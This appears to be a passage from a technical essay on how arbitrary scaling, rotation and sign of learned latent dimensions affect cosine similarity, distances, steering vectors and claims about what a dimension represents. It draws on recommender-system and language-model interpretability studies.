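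The sign of a learned dimension is arbitrary, so a higher value could mean more or less of the underlying factor. If the dimension tracks a ball's height, one pair of images in which the ball is known to rise settles the direction. Even then, it is safer to read a higher value as more of the factor than to read a positive value that way, because an offset or an increasing function can change a value's sign but preserves the order of values.

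**Adding 5 to a latent can be a large or small change, depending on the latent's scale.** If the latent is a ball's position, 5 metres would take the ball out of the picture, whereas 5 millimetres would hardly move it. Xi and Bloem-Reddy consider the common demonstration in which researchers encode an image, shift one latent by a fixed amount and decode the result. All equivalent models give the same image for every dimension and step size only if their codes differ by no more than an offset. Under the guarantee in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, adding one column of the decoder to a language model's activations changes a single concept, but by an unknown amount.

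A step of two standard deviations along a learned dimension is the same intervention however the dimension is scaled, provided everyone computes the standard deviation on the same data. Murphy and Brostow (2026) use a similar rule in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. When they change a language model's activations at a layer, they set the step size to the median length of the activations at that layer.

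Some relations between variables, such as independence, can be recovered even when the variables' values cannot. If two variables are independent, any function of one is independent of any function of the other. Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out that certain tests of causal direction rely only on independence between an observed variable and a latent. These tests still work when each latent is known only up to a nonlinear function.

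### Cosine similarity under rescaling

Researchers often compare whole codes instead of single dimensions. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Rotating the code leaves all cosines unchanged because it preserves angles, but rescaling the axes separately changes them.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied this problem in recommender systems. Let X be a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, such as a film, showing what each user has watched. The model learns two matrices A and B so that

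X ≈ XABᵀ

The rows of XA are vectors for the users, the rows of B are vectors for the items, and the predicted score is the dot product of the two. For any invertible diagonal matrix D,

(XAD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = XADD⁻¹Bᵀ = XABᵀ

so rescaling the users' axes and applying the inverse to the items' axes leaves every prediction unchanged. One common training objective is

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

The training objective depends on A and B only through ABᵀ, so it cannot determine D. But the cosines between items depend on D, as the following example shows.

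| | Item 1 | Item 2 | User | Predicted scores | Cosine between items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (6, 3) | 9 and 3 | 0 |
| Items' first axis tripled | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (2, 3) | 9 and 3 | 0.8 |
| Items' second axis tripled | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | (6, 1) | 9 and 3 | −0.8 |

If we multiply the first axis by t, the cosine is (t² − 1)/(t² + 1), which can take any value between −1 and 1, so the same predictions are compatible with the items being almost identical, unrelated or almost opposite.

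Some cosines cannot vary this much when the coordinates are rescaled. If one vector is a positive multiple of another, their cosine is 1 in any units. Positive rescaling also cannot make a cosine negative if no coordinate has opposite signs in the two vectors.

Steck and colleagues found an extreme case in which the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items. One choice of the rescaling D then makes the cosine between any two different items zero, so each item is similar only to itself. Another choice gives the same predictions but different item similarities.

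They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters, according to their preferences for the clusters. The learned vectors had 50 dimensions. Three rescalings of the same solution, none of them extreme, gave visibly different patterns of cosines between items. They compared the patterns only by eye and did not score how well each one recovered the clusters.

Another common objective penalises the two sets of vectors separately:

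‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Penalizing squared lengths with weight λ removes the freedom to rescale. Suppose that on one axis the squares of the users' values sum to 64 and those of the items' values sum to 4, which adds 68λ to the objective. Halving the users' values and doubling the items' values leaves the predictions unchanged, but both sums become 16, which adds only 32λ. Training therefore settles on one scale for each axis, and the only remaining freedom is a rotation, which does not affect cosines.

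The cosines are then unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity in meaning. They also suggest training the model on cosines directly, or comparing users by their predicted scores, XABᵀ, which do not depend on D. They prove their results only for linear models, but expect similar or worse problems in deep networks.

### Two responses

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result but attributes it to the training objective, since training on dot products does nothing to make the angles informative. Bouhsine argues that if every item vector must have length 1 during training, the cosines are well defined because rescaling would break this constraint. CLIP, which matches images with captions, normalises its vectors during training. Bouhsine acknowledges that normalising after training does not solve the problem. In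 the table above, the cosine between (3, 1) and (3, −1) is still 0.8 after both vectors are shortened to length 1.

Bouhsine's proof needs an extra condition. Suppose the items are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and the first axis is multiplied by √1.5 and the second by √0.5. Both vectors still have length 1, but their cosine changes from 0 to 0.5. The proof does not account for cases like this, where a longer first coordinate exactly compensates for a shorter second one. Adding an item at (1, 0) rules out this rescaling, which would change that item's length to about 1.22. In k dimensions, k items are enough if their lists of squared coordinates are linearly independent. A large and varied catalogue will normally meet this condition, so the defence holds for most practical systems of this kind.

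Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, concludes more broadly that if the next step in a network is linear, it can undo any invertible matrix applied to the activations, including one that mixes the axes. Cain therefore recommends either using quantities that no such transformation changes or first putting the activations into a declared standard form.

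Cain tested the effect on two small image classifiers. In a network for handwritten digits, the transformation changed cosines by 0.13 on average but left every prediction the same. Cain compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the transformation. The number of neighbours shared by the two lists, divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both, averaged 0.72. This means that about 8.4 of the ten neighbours remained, so about 16% changed, rather than the roughly 28% Cain reports. In a network for photographs, a stronger transformation changed the single nearest neighbour in about 37% of cases.

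These experiments show that the classifier would work equally well with other coordinates, but they don't show that training would ever produce those coordinates. For example, if the layer ends in a ReLU, its activations cannot be negative, and most choices of D would make some of them negative.

Cain suggests whitening as the standard form, which transforms the activations so that every direction has the same variance and different directions are uncorrelated. In the recommender example, dividing each axis by its root mean square turns (3, 1) and (3, −1) back into (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the cosine returns to 0. In general, cosines after whitening are the same for every invertible D.

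The whitening that provides this stability can also remove similarity between items. With only two items in two dimensions, it makes them perpendicular even if they were almost identical. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proves a related result, that a score for comparing two networks cannot distinguish between representations with at least as many dimensions as examples if it is unchanged by every invertible linear map. Whitening also gives small variations as much weight as large ones. In Cain's digit network, the variances ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched the direction with the least variance about 49 times as much as the one with the most.

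For language models, several researchers have replaced the ordinary angle with one that accounts for how the vectors are distributed. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) does this with the covariance of the vectors that a model uses to score possible next words, which amounts to whitening them. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) compared activations for 128 entities from the database Wikidata. A shared dominant direction raised the ordinary cosines even between unrelated entities, but under a different inner product the angles centred near 90 degrees. Such angles are plausible for unrelated entities, but they are weak evidence by themselves because whitening can make even similar vectors perpendicular.

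Distances have the same problem as angles. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* addresses this by measuring the distance between two latent points as the length of the shortest path between their images, passing only through images that the decoder can produce. For a small ball, the path from height 2 to height 8 covers twice as much motion as the path from 2 to 5, although the pixels differ by the same amount in both cases because the ball's two positions don't overlap. Two equivalent models give the same path length even if an arbitrary smooth invertible map relates their codes.

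A test of the method compared distances between the same 100 pairs of images in 30 models trained from different starting points. Path lengths varied less between models than straight-line distances in the code, for both digits and faces. The theorem requires that the decoder never map two latents to the same image, which the face model did not guarantee. The researcher must also choose how to measure differences between images, and computing the paths is much slower than computing straight lines.

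How much these ambiguities matter in practice depends on how much trained models differ. Murphy and Brostow looked for the directions in a language model's activations that most increase its tendency to produce a given word. They fitted a rotation from one model's directions to another's using 6,000 words, then tested it on 300 others. The rotated directions achieved 92% of the steering effect of those produced by the best unrestricted linear map. This suggests that the angles between these directions are largely shared across models, even though the models' symmetries would allow much larger differences. Individual axes may still not correspond, because a rotation can mix them all.

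### Studying one frozen network

Once a network is trained, its weights are fixed, and so are the order and scale of its latent dimensions. Dimension 7, for example, is a definite function of the input, and researchers can find out what it does by looking at examples and changing its value. One could therefore argue that the permutation and rescaling ambiguity doesn't matter to someone studying a single trained network.

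An experiment can show what a single learned dimension does in the network without relying on a theorem. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders* used biographies labelled by gender to find the dimension most strongly correlated with the label. It then added the corresponding decoder column to the activations of the language model Gemma while Gemma continued prompts about professions associated with men in the data, such as the head of a technology company. As the strength of the addition increased, female pronouns came to dominate the text.

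The result is consistent with the test for claims, because labels and interventions are additional data that can distinguish between codes the original training data could not. Numerical claims can also be definite when they are about a particular network. For example, anyone with access to the network can check whether adding 5 to dimension 7 reverses its answer on a given set of prompts.

The order of two dimensions' values cannot explain a network's behaviour, because rescaling can reverse that order without changing the output. Suppose dimension 3 has the value 3 and an outgoing weight of 2, while dimension 5 has the value 4 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. Dimension 5 has the larger value, but if we halved it and doubled its weight, dimension 3 would have the larger value. Each dimension's contribution to the output, its value times its weight, would still be 6 for dimension 3 and 2 for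 dimension 5, so the contributions can be used to explain the network's behaviour.

Interventions also do not identify a unique direction for a concept. If the output depends only on the first of two activations, adding (1, 0) has the same effect as adding (1, 5). Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument for steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change traits such as politeness. If small changes in some direction have no effect on the output for any prompt, we can add any amount of that direction to a steering vector without changing its effect, as long as the output remains approximately linear in the activations.

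In tests of two language models on five traits, adding random perpendicular vectors to the steering vectors changed the measured trait by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other. Both are below 0.2, the usual threshold for a negligible effect. The added vectors had length 1, so the test is demanding only if the steering vectors were not much longer.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared steering vectors from two different extraction methods. In one case the vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet the measured sentiment differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This could mean that very different directions have the same effect, or that neither vector changed the sentiment much, since the 0.19 figure compares the two vectors with each other and not with unsteered text.

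To claim that a dimension tracks a property of the world, we need to know more than that it is a definite function of the input. In the earlier example, the first number in the code is the position a body will reach in half a second, p + 0.5v. If all the labelled images show balls at rest, v is zero and this number matches the height perfectly. For a ball moving at 2 metres per second, it is off by a metre. Showing that dimension 7 tracks height therefore requires examples in which height, velocity and anything else the dimension might contain vary independently. If changing dimension 7 makes the decoder draw a higher ball, that shows how the decoder uses the value, but not whether the encoder also changes the value in response to something else.

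| Claim about dimension 7 | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| In this network, it is high on these inputs | The recorded values |
| In this network, adding 5 changes the output in a certain way | Interventions on the relevant inputs |
| It tracks the height of the red ball and nothing else | Labelled scenes in which the other variables change independently, or a theorem whose assumptions hold |
| Dimension 7 does the same in another run | Tests on the other run |

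Another training run may represent the same height in dimension 2 with the sign reversed, or it may have no matching feature, as the experiments with sparse autoencoders showed. Researchers can still reuse the labelled examples and interventions to look for a dimension that behaves the same way.
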